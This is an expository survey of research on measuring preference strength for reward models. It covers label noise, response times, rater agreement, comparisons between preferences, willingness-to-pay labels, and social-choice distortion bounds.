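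The lower kappa for multilingual pairs does not mean that those raters disagreed more. Kappa measures disagreement relative to the spread of the labels, so hedging lowers it even when the typical distance between two raters' labels stays the same. Multiplying 1 − kappa by the variance of the labels removes most of this effect, and gives about 0.41 for the multilingual pairs and 0.43 for the general ones. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, also discusses how an uneven distribution of labels affects estimates of reliability.

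If a dataset records who gave each label, an analyst can correct for differences in how people use the rating scale. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) did this for 1,394 people who had scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. For each person, it fitted a line that predicts their scores from a reward model's output, then pulled that line towards the average line, more strongly for people with few ratings. This reduced the typical error in predicting a score by 8.6%, from 25.5 points to 23.3.

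Most of the gain came from correcting the height of the lines, which varies because some people give higher scores to everything. Correcting only the height reduced the error by 7.5%, compared with 0.7% for correcting only the slope. But height has no effect on a comparison, because adding ten points to every answer leaves the differences between them unchanged. The slope does affect those differences, because it reflects how much a person stretches or compresses the scale. A shallow slope can also mean that the person's tastes differ from the reward model's, which rescaling would not fix.

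The reward model's accuracy stayed at 68.3% after the correction because stretching or shifting one person's scale does not change which answer that person ranks higher. Judged by accuracy alone, the raters' different scales would therefore seem harmless.

### What happens when labels are scrambled?

Deliberately changing labels can also show how much their exact values matter. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved HelpSteer2 labels by one step, RewardBench accuracy barely changed, even when every label was moved. RM-Bench results also changed little, ranging from 64.7% to 67.3% after the moves, compared with 65.4% for the original labels.

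They compare these moves to the errors of raters who consistently misplace their thresholds. But Rosa's labels are always too strong, whereas these moves were up or down at random.

Moving the labels changed the strengths considerably. Given the label frequencies in HelpSteer2, the correlation between the original and moved labels is still about 0.86 when every label moves, mainly because no preference changes sides. Among pairs with a preferred answer, the correlation between the original and moved strengths is only about 0.55. Accuracy did not fall despite this loss of detail, which suggests that the exact level of strength contributed little to it.

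The main argument for robustness is that upward and downward shifts in the labels cancel over thousands of similar pairs, so a model can still learn the average strength. Afsharrad and colleagues found that as they shifted more of the training labels, the model still predicted the original labels on new pairs almost as well. The model may still have been learning the strengths, so its steady accuracy doesn't show that they were useless. The experiment supports robustness to small errors that cancel, but it doesn't show how much the exact level helps.

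A harsher test replaced labels with random ones, which can reverse the preference.

| Share of labels replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Accuracy on RM-Bench was about the same with a quarter of the labels replaced at random, but accuracy fell once many preferences pointed the wrong way. Random replacement also destroys information about strength, so the table does not show how much of the drop came from wrong preferences and how much from lost strength information. A better test for the errors that HelpSteer3 may contain would be to strengthen every label on one topic, leave the other labels unchanged, and check whether the reward gaps on that topic grow.

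The test would have to measure the reward gaps, because they can shrink with little change in accuracy. Wu trained two reward models with the plain Bradley–Terry loss after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of pairs. Swapping 10% of pairs lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap was more sensitive, falling by half with 16% of pairs swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

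The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern. If 90% of raters prefer answer B and we reverse a tenth of all choices, B's share falls to 82%. The reward gap that fits the data shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5, but B is still ahead.

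## Can strength be measured without a rating scale?

Rosa and Tom agree about every pair of answers but disagree about where "much better" begins. A developer could avoid this problem by replacing strength labels with other measures, such as timing how long a rater takes to choose, counting how many other raters make the same choice, or asking which of two preferences is stronger.

### How long a choice takes

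People tend to choose quickly when one option is clearly better and slowly when the two are close. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until there is enough of it to decide. After time t, the evidence in favour of answer B is

evidence = v × t + random fluctuation,

where v is how much better B is for that person. The person picks B when the evidence reaches a, and picks A if it falls to −a first. A larger a means more caution. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the two formulas that matter here:

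P(B) = σ(2av) and average time = a × tanh(av) / v.

The first equation is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of 2av. In the second equation, tanh levels off at 1, so when a preference is already strong, doubling its strength roughly halves the time.

Choices alone reveal only the product of a (how cautious people are) and v (how large the difference between the options is). If people were twice as cautious and the differences were half as large, they would make the same choices but take four times as long. Response times can therefore resolve an ambiguity that remains even with unlimited win–loss data.

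In this model, the Fisher information about v from the choice and the time together equals the average time, and the information from the choice alone is 4a²P(1 − P). The choice alone therefore provides a fraction g/sinh(g) of the total, where g is the reward gap, and the time adds the rest.

| Reward gap | Chance of picking B | Average time, relative to an even pair | Share of the information in the choice alone |
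|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 | 85% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 | 55% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.48 | 15% |

Response time adds no information when the two answers are evenly matched, but at a gap of 4, one timed choice gives as much information as about seven untimed ones. Sawarni and colleagues prove a related result for linear reward models. The estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when response times are not used, and much more slowly when they are. But developers who follow the usual advice to compare answers of similar quality will mostly collect the pairs for which timing helps least.

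If we score a choice of B as 1 and a choice of A as −1, the average choice divided by the average time is v/a, the strength of the preference (v) divided by the rater's caution (a). *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) estimates strength this way from repeated answers to the same question. Raters of chatbot answers usually see each pair once, so Sawarni and colleagues train a model to predict the average time for each pair. They designed their loss so that small errors in the predicted time have almost no effect on the reward. This loss beat the ordinary one on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, including preferences between images.

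Response times could also help when raters disagree. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, weight each choice by a function of its response time. They prove that the average of these weighted choices converges to the population's average strength of preference, even if each person chooses only once. The proof assumes that everyone is equally cautious. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows theoretically that a model given only a few choices from a new kind of rater cannot always adapt to that rater's preferences, but can if it also has response times.

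Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, their estimate of the average preference scored about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for estimates from choices alone. The choices-only scores left little room for improvement, and comparing two sums of money takes almost no reading.

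### What else takes time

With chatbot answers, most of the recorded time may be reading time. The two answers about the gold and silver necklaces totaled 409 words. A person who reads 240 words a minute needs 102 seconds to read them, and one who reads 200 needs 123. This difference of about 20 seconds is unrelated to how strongly either person prefers an answer, and it could easily exceed the time they spend deciding.

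Sawarni and colleagues allow for a fixed delay for perceiving the options, but note that for language tasks this delay may depend on the text. Tiredness, boredom, practice and pay also affect how quickly people choose. Some slow choices even reflect strong feelings, because people may deliberate for a long time between two options they value highly for different reasons.

### Ranking comparisons within groups

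*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids modelling these influences by assuming only that, among similar comparisons by the same person, faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences. It never compares Tom's 40 seconds with Rosa's 60, because 40 might be slow for Tom and 60 quick for Rosa.

The method first sorts the comparisons into groups, such as all of one rater's comparisons of texts of similar length. It then ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and adds, at the bottom, an imaginary comparison with a reward gap of zero. Training adjusts the reward model to make this ranking probable.

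Suppose Rosa chose an answer in 20 seconds for one pair, 35 for a second and 60 for a third, and the reward model gives the chosen answers leads of 2, 1 and 0.5. The probability of the ranking comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to lists. It fills each place in turn, and a comparison's chance of taking the next place is proportional to e raised to its reward gap:

P(ranking) = e² / (e² + e¹ + e^0.5 + 1) × e¹ / (e¹ + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 0.18.

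The 1 in each denominator is e⁰, for the imaginary comparison. The loss is −log 0.18, or 1.70. If the model reversed the leads, giving 0.5 to the fastest choice and 2 to the slowest, the loss would be 3.58. The plain Bradley–Terry loss is 0.91 in both cases, because it doesn't use the times.

The model learns the direction of each preference from the imaginary comparison. If the model gave a rejected answer the higher reward, the reward gap would be negative and would rank below zero. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss, so developers can mix in comparisons that have no strength signal.

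Using only the order also limits the effect of outliers. If Rosa goes to lunch in the middle of a comparison, that comparison drops to the bottom of her list, but the hour she was away has no further effect.

### Simulated raters

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true strengths. Each training set had 50 comparisons in five groups, with a different typical speed in each group. In the first row of the table, these speed differences are the only noise. In the second, random noise affects both the choices and the times. In the third, a drift-diffusion model generates the choices and times together.

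| Simulated data | Bradley–Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank without groups | ResponseRank with shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% | 69.0% |
| Separate noise | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% | 67.3% |
| Drift-diffusion | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 67.2% |

The gain is smallest, at 1.4 percentage points, under the model with the most support from psychology. Without groups, the method does worse than ignoring response times altogether. (Kaufmann and colleagues write that this version stays slightly above the Bradley–Terry baseline, but in their own tables it is four to six points below.)

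To test whether the models had learned the sizes of the differences, they also correlated the absolute true difference with the absolute predicted one across many pairs of items. This correlation does not depend on the units of reward. It rose from 0.53 to 0.68 with separate noise and from 0.50 to 0.56 with drift-diffusion. Calculating it requires the true differences, which nobody has for human preferences.

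### Four signals on the same data

The more important test used MultiPref, a dataset in which four raters compared each pair, marked their preference as clear or slight, and were timed. After removing long texts, Kaufmann and colleagues had 9,846 pairs and kept 2,000 of them for testing. They drew one of the four judgements at random for each training pair, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and repeated the procedure with 30 random splits. They then ranked comparisons by four signals, including random numbers as a control.

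| Signal | MultiPref | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry, three passes) | 70.9% | 78.4% | 52.6% |
| None (Bradley–Terry, two passes) | 74.2% | 77.8% | 51.1% |
| Random numbers | 72.2% | 76.3% | 47.7% |
| Response time | 72.4% | 74.0% | 47.2% |
| Stated strength | 73.9% | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| Agreement | 75.4% (half the data) | 80.0% | 55.6% |

Response time did no better than random numbers as a measure of strength. On RewardBench 2, a newer and harder benchmark, models trained with either one scored about five points below the model that ignored strength, because the loss trained them to order their reward gaps in a way that meant little.

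Response time was a poor measure of preference strength partly because the timer kept running while raters labeled the strength of their preference, judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and gave reasons. For a typical rater, time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length and only −0.08 with agreement among raters. The second correlation weakened to −0.05 when only texts of similar length were compared, so the slight link between time and strength was largely due to length. A fairer test would record the choice before asking the other questions.

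Using stated strength raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points, which could be chance. Ranking within each rater's own labels is still a sensible way to handle Rosa's and Tom's different thresholds, because it never compares her "clear" with his. But two labels allow only a coarse ranking. A third of the comparisons had no partner with a different label, so the method reverted to the plain loss for those.

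### Agreement among raters

Agreement was the only signal that clearly helped, with a gain of 3.0 points on RewardBench 2. Kaufmann and colleagues calculated it as

agreement = [ (clear for − clear against) + 0.5 × (slight for − slight against) ] / number of raters,

where "for" counts raters who preferred the chosen answer. The score therefore includes strength labels as well as votes, and it mixes size with confidence. If all four raters slightly prefer the answer without the spelling mistake, the score is 0.5. If three clearly prefer one poem and the fourth clearly prefers the other, it is also 0.5.

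Four votes are also a crude measure. Four raters will all choose an answer 41% of the time when 80% of people prefer it, and 81% of the time when 95% do.

The comparison with Bradley–Terry is uneven because agreement used all four judgements of each pair, while the plain Bradley–Terry loss used only one. Kaufmann and colleagues report that agreement matched the plain loss on RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer pairs, but it needed 2.8 times as many judgements in total.

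The results on smaller training sets allow a rough comparison at equal cost, since four judgements on a quarter of the pairs cost as much as one judgement on every pair. With 20% and 30% of the pairs, agreement scored 37.7% and 41.2% on RewardBench 2, far below the plain loss's 52.6% with one judgement on every pair. On MultiPref's own test pairs, agreement scored 74.5% and 75.0%, against 70.9% for the plain loss, which reached 74.2% if training stopped after two passes. The smaller training sets meant fewer training steps, which may explain some of the shortfall on RewardBench 2. Even so, I would not pay for extra raters just to measure strength. A developer who already has several judgements per pair can use them at no further cost.

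How the developer uses the agreement scores matters. Using them as soft labels in the plain loss raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.5 points, again within the range of chance. Ranking is more sensitive to errors, though. When Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled half of the agreement scores, the full rankings did worse than plain Bradley–Terry, while rankings of only two comparisons held up much better.

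### Which of two preferences is stronger?

A rater who can't say whether B is "much better" than A may still know that this preference is stronger than another one. Comparing preferences in this way doesn't require a threshold for "much better", which Rosa and Tom might set differently. As Kaufmann and colleagues note, Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet showed in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, the order of the differences between items is enough to determine the items' values, apart from the zero point and the unit.

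Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, use the reward gap of the weaker preference as the loss margin for the stronger one:

loss = −log σ( gap of stronger preference − gap of weaker preference ).

If the gap between the tap answers is larger than the gap between two poems, and the model currently puts the poems 0.8 apart, the loss margin for the tap answers is 0.8. Training treats that 0.8 as fixed, because otherwise it could lower the loss by shrinking and eventually reversing the gap between the poems. Chittepu and colleagues apply the method to DPO, where the gaps are implicit rewards. To keep training stable, they limit the loss margin to between 0 and 10 and calculate it from a slowly changing copy of the model.

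A preference directly affects training only when it is the stronger of the two in its pair. If the developer pairs preferences at random, one that is stronger than just 10% of the others will seldom be the stronger one, so the method gives most weight to strong preferences, much as a scaled loss does. Chittepu and colleagues also tried a balanced version in which every preference is the stronger one equally often.

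They tested both versions on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models scored the answers. The difference between two scores determined which preference was stronger. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The last column is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model, UltraRM, scored the model's answer above plain DPO's.

| Method | Accuracy on new pairs | RewardBench | Wins against plain DPO |
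|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 75.5% | – |
| Loss margin of 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 75.8% | 54.9% |
| Loss margin equal to the score difference | 71.9% | 77.5% | 61.3% |
| Scaled by the score difference | 72.1% | 77.1% | 53.7% |
| Preferences over preferences, random | 71.1% | 78.9% | 62.4% |
| Preferences over preferences, balanced | 80.0% | 76.7% | 57.8% |

The second row is the control missing from the HelpSteer3 experiments. Training with a constant loss margin, which carries no information about strength, gave a win rate of 54.9%, while training with a margin based on the scores gave 61.3%. Information about strength therefore seems to help, unless the improvement came from score differences that were larger on average than the constant margin of 1.

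The random version has the best RewardBench score and win rate, but it leads the score-based loss margin by only about one point on each. It also trained on twice as many examples. When the other methods were given a second pass through the data, the best of them still had a lower win rate, at 59.5%.

The balanced version's 80% accuracy probably doesn't come from information about strength. Its accuracy rose slightly when Chittepu and colleagues randomly reversed up to half of the strength judgements, and reversing half makes the judgements random. But win rates fell in that test, so they depended at least partly on correct judgements.

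A second noise test, in which errors were more likely when two preferences had similar strengths, gave a different result. From the lowest noise level to the highest, the accuracy of judgements between preferences whose score differences were four points apart fell from 98% to 56%, but the random version's win rate rose from 56% to 59%. Chittepu and colleagues see this as robustness to raters' mistakes, but if nearly random judgements work as well as accurate ones, the benefit may not come from the judgements.

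In a more realistic experiment, GPT-4.1-mini labeled the stronger preference in each pair. With 5,000 preferences, the random version won 62.2% of comparisons against plain DPO, and the score-based loss margin won 56.9%. On RewardBench, all the methods scored between 73.0% and 73.8%.

Nobody judged the strength of a preference in any of these experiments. Chittepu and colleagues argue that people find it easier to say which of two preferences is stronger than to use a rating scale. This is plausible, but a rater has to keep two questions and four answers in mind. Asking after each pair whether the choice was clearer than the previous one would reduce the effort. Kaufmann and colleagues describe another method, DistQ, which shows people two comparisons, asks which is easier, and has them answer only that one.

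### Sliders

Robotics researchers had the same lack of information when they taught robots from people's choices between two movements. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), Nils Wilde and colleagues replaced the choice with a slider. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the slider runs from −1 to 1, and its distance from the centre represents the difference in reward between the two movements.

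A slider is a rating scale with more steps, and steps beyond the first few add very little information. It also doesn't make people use the scale in the same way.

### Cost, noise and manipulation

| Measure | Extra cost | Main sources of error | How a rater could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | A timer | Length of text, reading speed, breaks, other questions | Wait, or click at once |
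| Agreement | More raters for each pair | Few votes, differences in taste | Hard to do alone |
| Preference over preferences | One more question, and perhaps two more answers to read | Unknown for human raters | Always call one kind of preference stronger |
| Slider | A few seconds | Different uses of the scale | Push it to the end |

Response time is probably the easiest measure to distort, even unintentionally, though it is also the easiest to collect. A rater paid per task who rushes through everything will appear to have strong preferences about everything. In MultiPref, ranking response times from all raters together did worse than random numbers on the dataset's own test pairs, and Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that fast, careless raters may be one reason.

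Ranking within each rater's own comparisons removes the effect of a rater being fast throughout. It also protects against the simplest kind of exaggeration. If Tom calls every preference "clear", his labels are all tied, and each of his comparisons counts as an ordinary choice. Asking which of two preferences is stronger gives the same protection, because a rater can't call both stronger.

Neither method stops Tom from exaggerating selectively. If he says "clear" only when the shorter answer wins, those preferences will top his ranking, and the reward model will learn larger gaps in favour of short answers. None of these measures makes him give anything up to exaggerate, whereas asking what he would pay for the better answer would.

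## When does the right choice depend on the size of preferences?

A developer can know which answer is better in every pair and still release the wrong model. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. Model A removes a dangerous error from a medical answer, while Model B leaves the error in place but slightly improves the spelling and style on the other two prompts.

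| Prompt | Better model | Benefit over the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 |
| Second prompt | B | 0.2 |
| Third prompt | B | 0.2 |

B leads by two wins to one, but A leads by 100 to 0.4 when we add up the benefits. B would need more than 500 such improvements to make up for the medical error. That might happen if users ask for polished prose far more often than for medical advice, so the frequency of each kind of prompt matters too.

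The sizes of the preferences matter here because neither model is better on every prompt. If A also won on the other two, the order would be enough, as it is when a developer picks the best of several answers to one prompt. Whitfill and Slocum suspect that training often has to favour some prompts over others. They followed 100 validation pairs through a DPO run and found that the loss rose on 27% of them while the average loss fell. Training may simply have generalised badly to some of those pairs.

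### Why more comparisons do not help

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the best model from choices alone, however many it has. They assume that the developer can rank any two models, that the ranking has no cycles or sudden jumps, and that mixing each of two models with the same third model never reverses their order. Under these assumptions, a model's value is the sum, over all prompts, of the average reward of its answers. The training data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one the developer prefers.

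The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Model 1 is better on the first prompt and model 2 is better on the second. Two developers agree about the better answer to each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second. They therefore prefer different models, yet their comparisons produce the same data. An algorithm that uses only this data must give both developers the same model, so one of them gets the wrong one. Such an algorithm can't be guaranteed to choose the right model, though it could still be right most of the time.

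The theorem assumes that the developer's choices contain no noise, which rules out Thurstone's method of inferring the sizes of preferences from upsets. With noise, repeated comparisons could in principle reveal the sizes, but they would help little here. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so the choice frequencies are close to 100% in both cases.

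The theorem covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Asking someone to choose between correcting the medical answer and polishing both of the others would settle the example without a number. Chittepu and colleagues suggest asking which of two preferences is stronger. This provides some of the missing information, but it can't show whether one large benefit outweighs several small ones unless the question combines the small ones.

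### Asking what a better answer is worth

Whitfill and Slocum measured the size of preferences directly by asking raters the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one, which economists call willingness to pay. Five raters, a mix of students and freelancers, gave more than 25,000 judgements on answers from the chatbot arena and from Anthropic's early preference data. One rater gave 6.34 for a pair in which the worse answer to a question about data structures was only a spreadsheet error code. Another pair, with two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family", got 0.13.

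The payments were hypothetical. The paper's opening figure describes them as coming out of a fixed budget for all prompts, but the instructions to raters mention no budget, and the conclusion lists one as future work. A budget would make raters spend less on one prompt to spend more on another. Without one, they can name a large sum without giving anything up.

Raters reported that stating the size of a preference took 6–10% longer than choosing alone. That is far below the 57% extra time at which exact sizes stop being worthwhile for evenly matched pairs, though that limit assumes the reported sizes are accurate. In a small test of agreement between raters, about 67% of the judgements matched.

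Whitfill and Slocum's version of DPO trains the implicit reward gap to equal the amount:

loss = (reward gap − amount)².

Unlike a loss margin, this also penalises a gap that is too large. If the amount is 0.2 and the gap is already 1, training narrows it.

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Raters chose the better answer to each prompt, gave an amount for the size of their preference, and then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the rater's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO, which uses only the choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The published percentages imply that training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 32 of these, DPO did in 4, and the rater was indifferent in the other 12.

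Both methods picked the same model in 88% of cases. This is good evidence that the amounts people give add up to something close to their overall judgement. It also suggests that the size of preferences seldom changes the decision.

Whitfill and Slocum then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the full dataset and checked how often it ranked new pairs correctly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorted the pairs by whether they differed in substance or in style.

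| New pairs | Ordinary DPO | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All, counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

Consistent with the theory, training on the size of preferences barely changes the total number of correct rankings, but the model gets more high-stakes pairs right and more low-stakes pairs wrong. An accuracy test such as RewardBench counts every pair equally, so it could miss this benefit entirely.

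The evidence is weak, though, because both models did little better than chance on the full set. Their accuracy also depended heavily on β, the penalty for moving away from the original model. With a β of 0.25 instead of 0.1, both ranked only 34% of pairs correctly. With a β of 0.01, training on amounts reached 65% and ordinary DPO 50%. Training on amounts helped on the weighted measure at all three settings, which is stronger evidence than any single score. On Arena Hard, the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 3.8% to 5.9%, or by about ten wins in 500 prompts.

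In a simulation where a reward model supplied exact preference sizes, training on them gave 50% more reward than training on choices. Training on sizes did better after 2,000 steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. The same reward model judged the results, so the experiment shows how much sizes help when they are reported without error.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley–Terry model, because the distribution of amounts has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. But the model assumes logistic noise around each pair's difference. It doesn't restrict how the differences vary across thousands of pairs, so the shape of this distribution doesn't test the model.

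### Perfect comparisons and a poor strategy

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, work out how much a developer can lose by knowing only the order of preferences. They treat prompts as voters and suppose that a language model has learned a fixed set of strategies, such as answering directly or checking each step, and that further training only changes which strategy it uses for which prompt. The model can't tell all prompts apart, so it sometimes has to use one strategy for a whole group.

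Suppose a direct answer is worth 1 on an easy problem and 0 on a hard one, while a carefully checked answer is worth 0.9 on both. If 80% of problems are easy and the model can't recognise them, direct answers win 80% of the comparisons, but their average value is 0.8, compared with 0.9 for checked answers. Win–loss comparisons would therefore favour the worse strategy even if everyone agreed about every problem.

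Zhao and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every pretrained model and every training algorithm, even if the algorithm can request unlimited, noiseless comparisons as it goes. In the worst case, the best reachable model outperforms the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. The result holds when prompts greatly outnumber strategies and the model can't sort the prompts finely.

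The square root comes from an older example in voting theory. Take 100 strategies and divide the prompts into ten equal groups, each with a different favourite. In one group the favourite is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. In the other nine groups every strategy is worth about 0.01, with the favourite ahead by a hair. The average benefits are then:

- 0.109 for using the first group's favourite everywhere
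- 0.009 for using any other strategy everywhere
- 0.019 for picking one of the ten favourites at random

If the rest of the rankings are symmetric, they don't show which group has the strong preference. An algorithm can then do no better than picking at random, which gets about a sixth of the possible benefit.

Noise in the choices does not always help reveal the size of preferences. If the benefit of an answer is its worth in the Bradley–Terry model, rather than the logarithm of that worth, choice frequencies reveal only the ratios between benefits. Two strategies worth 1 and 0.5 on one prompt produce the same 67% win rate as two worth 0.01 and 0.005 on another. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case loss under this kind of noise grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies.

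They also looked for the problem in practice, using two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions. One answer in each pair backtracked to check or correct itself. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, preferred the answer without backtracking in a large majority of cases. Because the test included only correct answers, it left out problems where backtracking determines whether the answer is right. Comparisons on those problems would favour backtracking, so the experiment supports only half of the argument.

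Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the loss below a fixed factor without requiring a number for every answer. The rule adds a few questions about the size of preferences to each ranking, and the number of questions grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Zhao and colleagues also suggest telling raters to declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better, which works where a coarse idea of success is enough.

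### A mild majority and a strongly affected minority

The same problem arises when the voters are people. Suppose that 20 people each value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while 80 others each value A at 0 and B at 0.1. B wins the vote by 80 to 20, but A provides a total benefit of 20 and B only 8. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this the problem of intensity in 1956, and saw no realistic solution because intensities are hard to observe.

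Voting theorists measure the loss by its distortion:

distortion = benefit of the best option / benefit of the option chosen.

A voting rule's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take across all the preferences people might have. A rule with a distortion of 1 always picks the best option. In the example, choosing B gives a ratio of 2.5.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out the distortion when people choose with some noise. Each person's benefits lie between 0 and 1, and the chance of preferring A to B is

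σ( c × (benefit of A − benefit of B) ),

where c measures how consistently people choose. With c = 5, members of the minority pick A 99% of the time and members of the majority pick B 62% of the time. The overall vote is almost exactly 50–50.

If each person faced the same choice many times, the 99% and 62% rates would show how strongly each one felt. When each person chooses only once, the two groups' choices combine into a single win rate of 50%. If there are also many other answers that each person values exactly as much as B, every comparison is an even split, so no method can pick out A, and a random guess will almost certainly miss it.

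Gölz and colleagues prove that with one choice per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(c/2) × (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c)).

This limit is 1.08 for c = 1, 2.5 for c = 5 and 5.0 for c = 10. It rises because people who choose more consistently reveal less about the strength of their preferences.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It trains a language model to give a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in an average vote. The standard method, which trains a reward model and then applies reinforcement learning, has a weaker guarantee. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a reward model trained on unlimited human choices, with no limits on its form, ranks answers by their average win rate against the alternatives. It therefore favours widely acceptable answers over ones with both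 strong supporters and strong opponents.

Gölz and colleagues also found that the standard method's distortion can grow exponentially with c when a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this to a mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the starting model writes. If the two match and the rewards are clipped, the standard method's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. Collecting comparisons on the starting model's own answers thus avoids the worst losses without any information about how strong the preferences are, but it does not avoid the loss in the 50–50 example.

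A developer can also avoid part of the conflict by giving different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes a way to do this for overlapping groups of users, with one comparison from each user. In a test with comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite that the model is free to give them, the group's distortion approaches 1. The method needs group membership to be informative about taste, and it can't help when one decision must apply to everyone.

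### What one extra mark can do

Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu (2019), in *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice*, ask how much a little information about preference strength would reduce the loss. They treat voters and candidates as points in space, and a voter is worse off the farther away the winner is. Distortion then compares the voters' total distance to the winner with their total distance to the best candidate, dividing the first by the second.

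Suppose a town is choosing between two sites for a clinic, P and Q, 10 km apart. Of its 100 residents, 51 live about halfway between the sites, a few metres closer to P, and 49 live next to Q. P wins the vote. The residents' distances to the clinic then total 745 km, compared with 255 km if Q had won. The ratio is 2.9, and it cannot exceed 3 in any two-site example.

The residents could also record whether one site is at least 1 + √2 (about 2.41) times as far away as the other. The 49 people near Q would say yes and the 51 in the middle would say no, which is enough to justify choosing Q. Abramowitz and colleagues show that this single yes-or-no answer reduces the worst case from 3 to 1.83, and that 1 + √2 is the best threshold.

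| Information from each voter | Two candidates | More than two (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Order only | 3 | 4.24 |
| Order and one threshold | 1.83 | 3.35 |
| Order and exact ratios | 1.41 | 2 |

With two candidates, most of the possible improvement comes from the single mark that separates strong preferences from weak ones. The weak preferences may not be necessary. With a threshold of 2, a rule that counts only strong preferences guarantees a distortion of 2, the same as a rule that also uses the weak ones. Meta similarly discarded weakly labeled pairs for Llama 3, although its raters were not voting on a shared outcome.

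The figures for more than two candidates are out of date. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) reports that later rules guarantee a distortion of 3 from rankings alone, which is lower than the 3.35 that Abramowitz and colleagues achieved with a threshold. The paper also shows that marks can still bring the worst case below 3 if voters must use them whenever the difference is large enough. If marks are voluntary, the worst case doesn't improve, because it's possible that nobody uses them.

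Even compulsory marks help less as the number of candidates grows. Abbaszadeh and colleagues' lower bound implies that, even with the best threshold, no rule that always names one winner can guarantee a distortion below about 2.4 for ten candidates, or 2.9 for a hundred. Their rule does much better when every voter has a strong preference near the top of the ranking, which they think is common in real elections.

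Assuming that preferences reflect distances makes the problem easier, because two people who both live near one site can't disagree much about another. *Voting with Intensive Preferences* (Kahng, Latifian and Shah, 2023) studies marks without that assumption. In its example, a professor asks students to rank four restaurants. Meera, a vegetarian, ranks them b, d, c, a and marks the step from d to c as large, since c and a have little she can eat. A mark means that the lower option is worth at most a fixed fraction of the higher one, such as half. The paper assumes that each voter's benefits from all the options add up to 1.

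A rule that ignores such marks can do much worse than one that uses them. In a version of the example with 100 strategies, suppose the group with a strong preference marks every step in its rankings as at least a halving. A rule that uses the marks can then guarantee at least a quarter of the best total, however many candidates there are. A rule that ignores them can still fall short of the best total by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of candidates.

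But even when the marks are compulsory, that square root remains in the worst case for rules that may choose at random. A mark describes only the step between neighbours in a ranking, and it may be missing where it would be most useful. Asking about a few well-chosen pairs can keep the loss below a fixed factor, so which differences people have to describe matters as well as how precisely they describe them.

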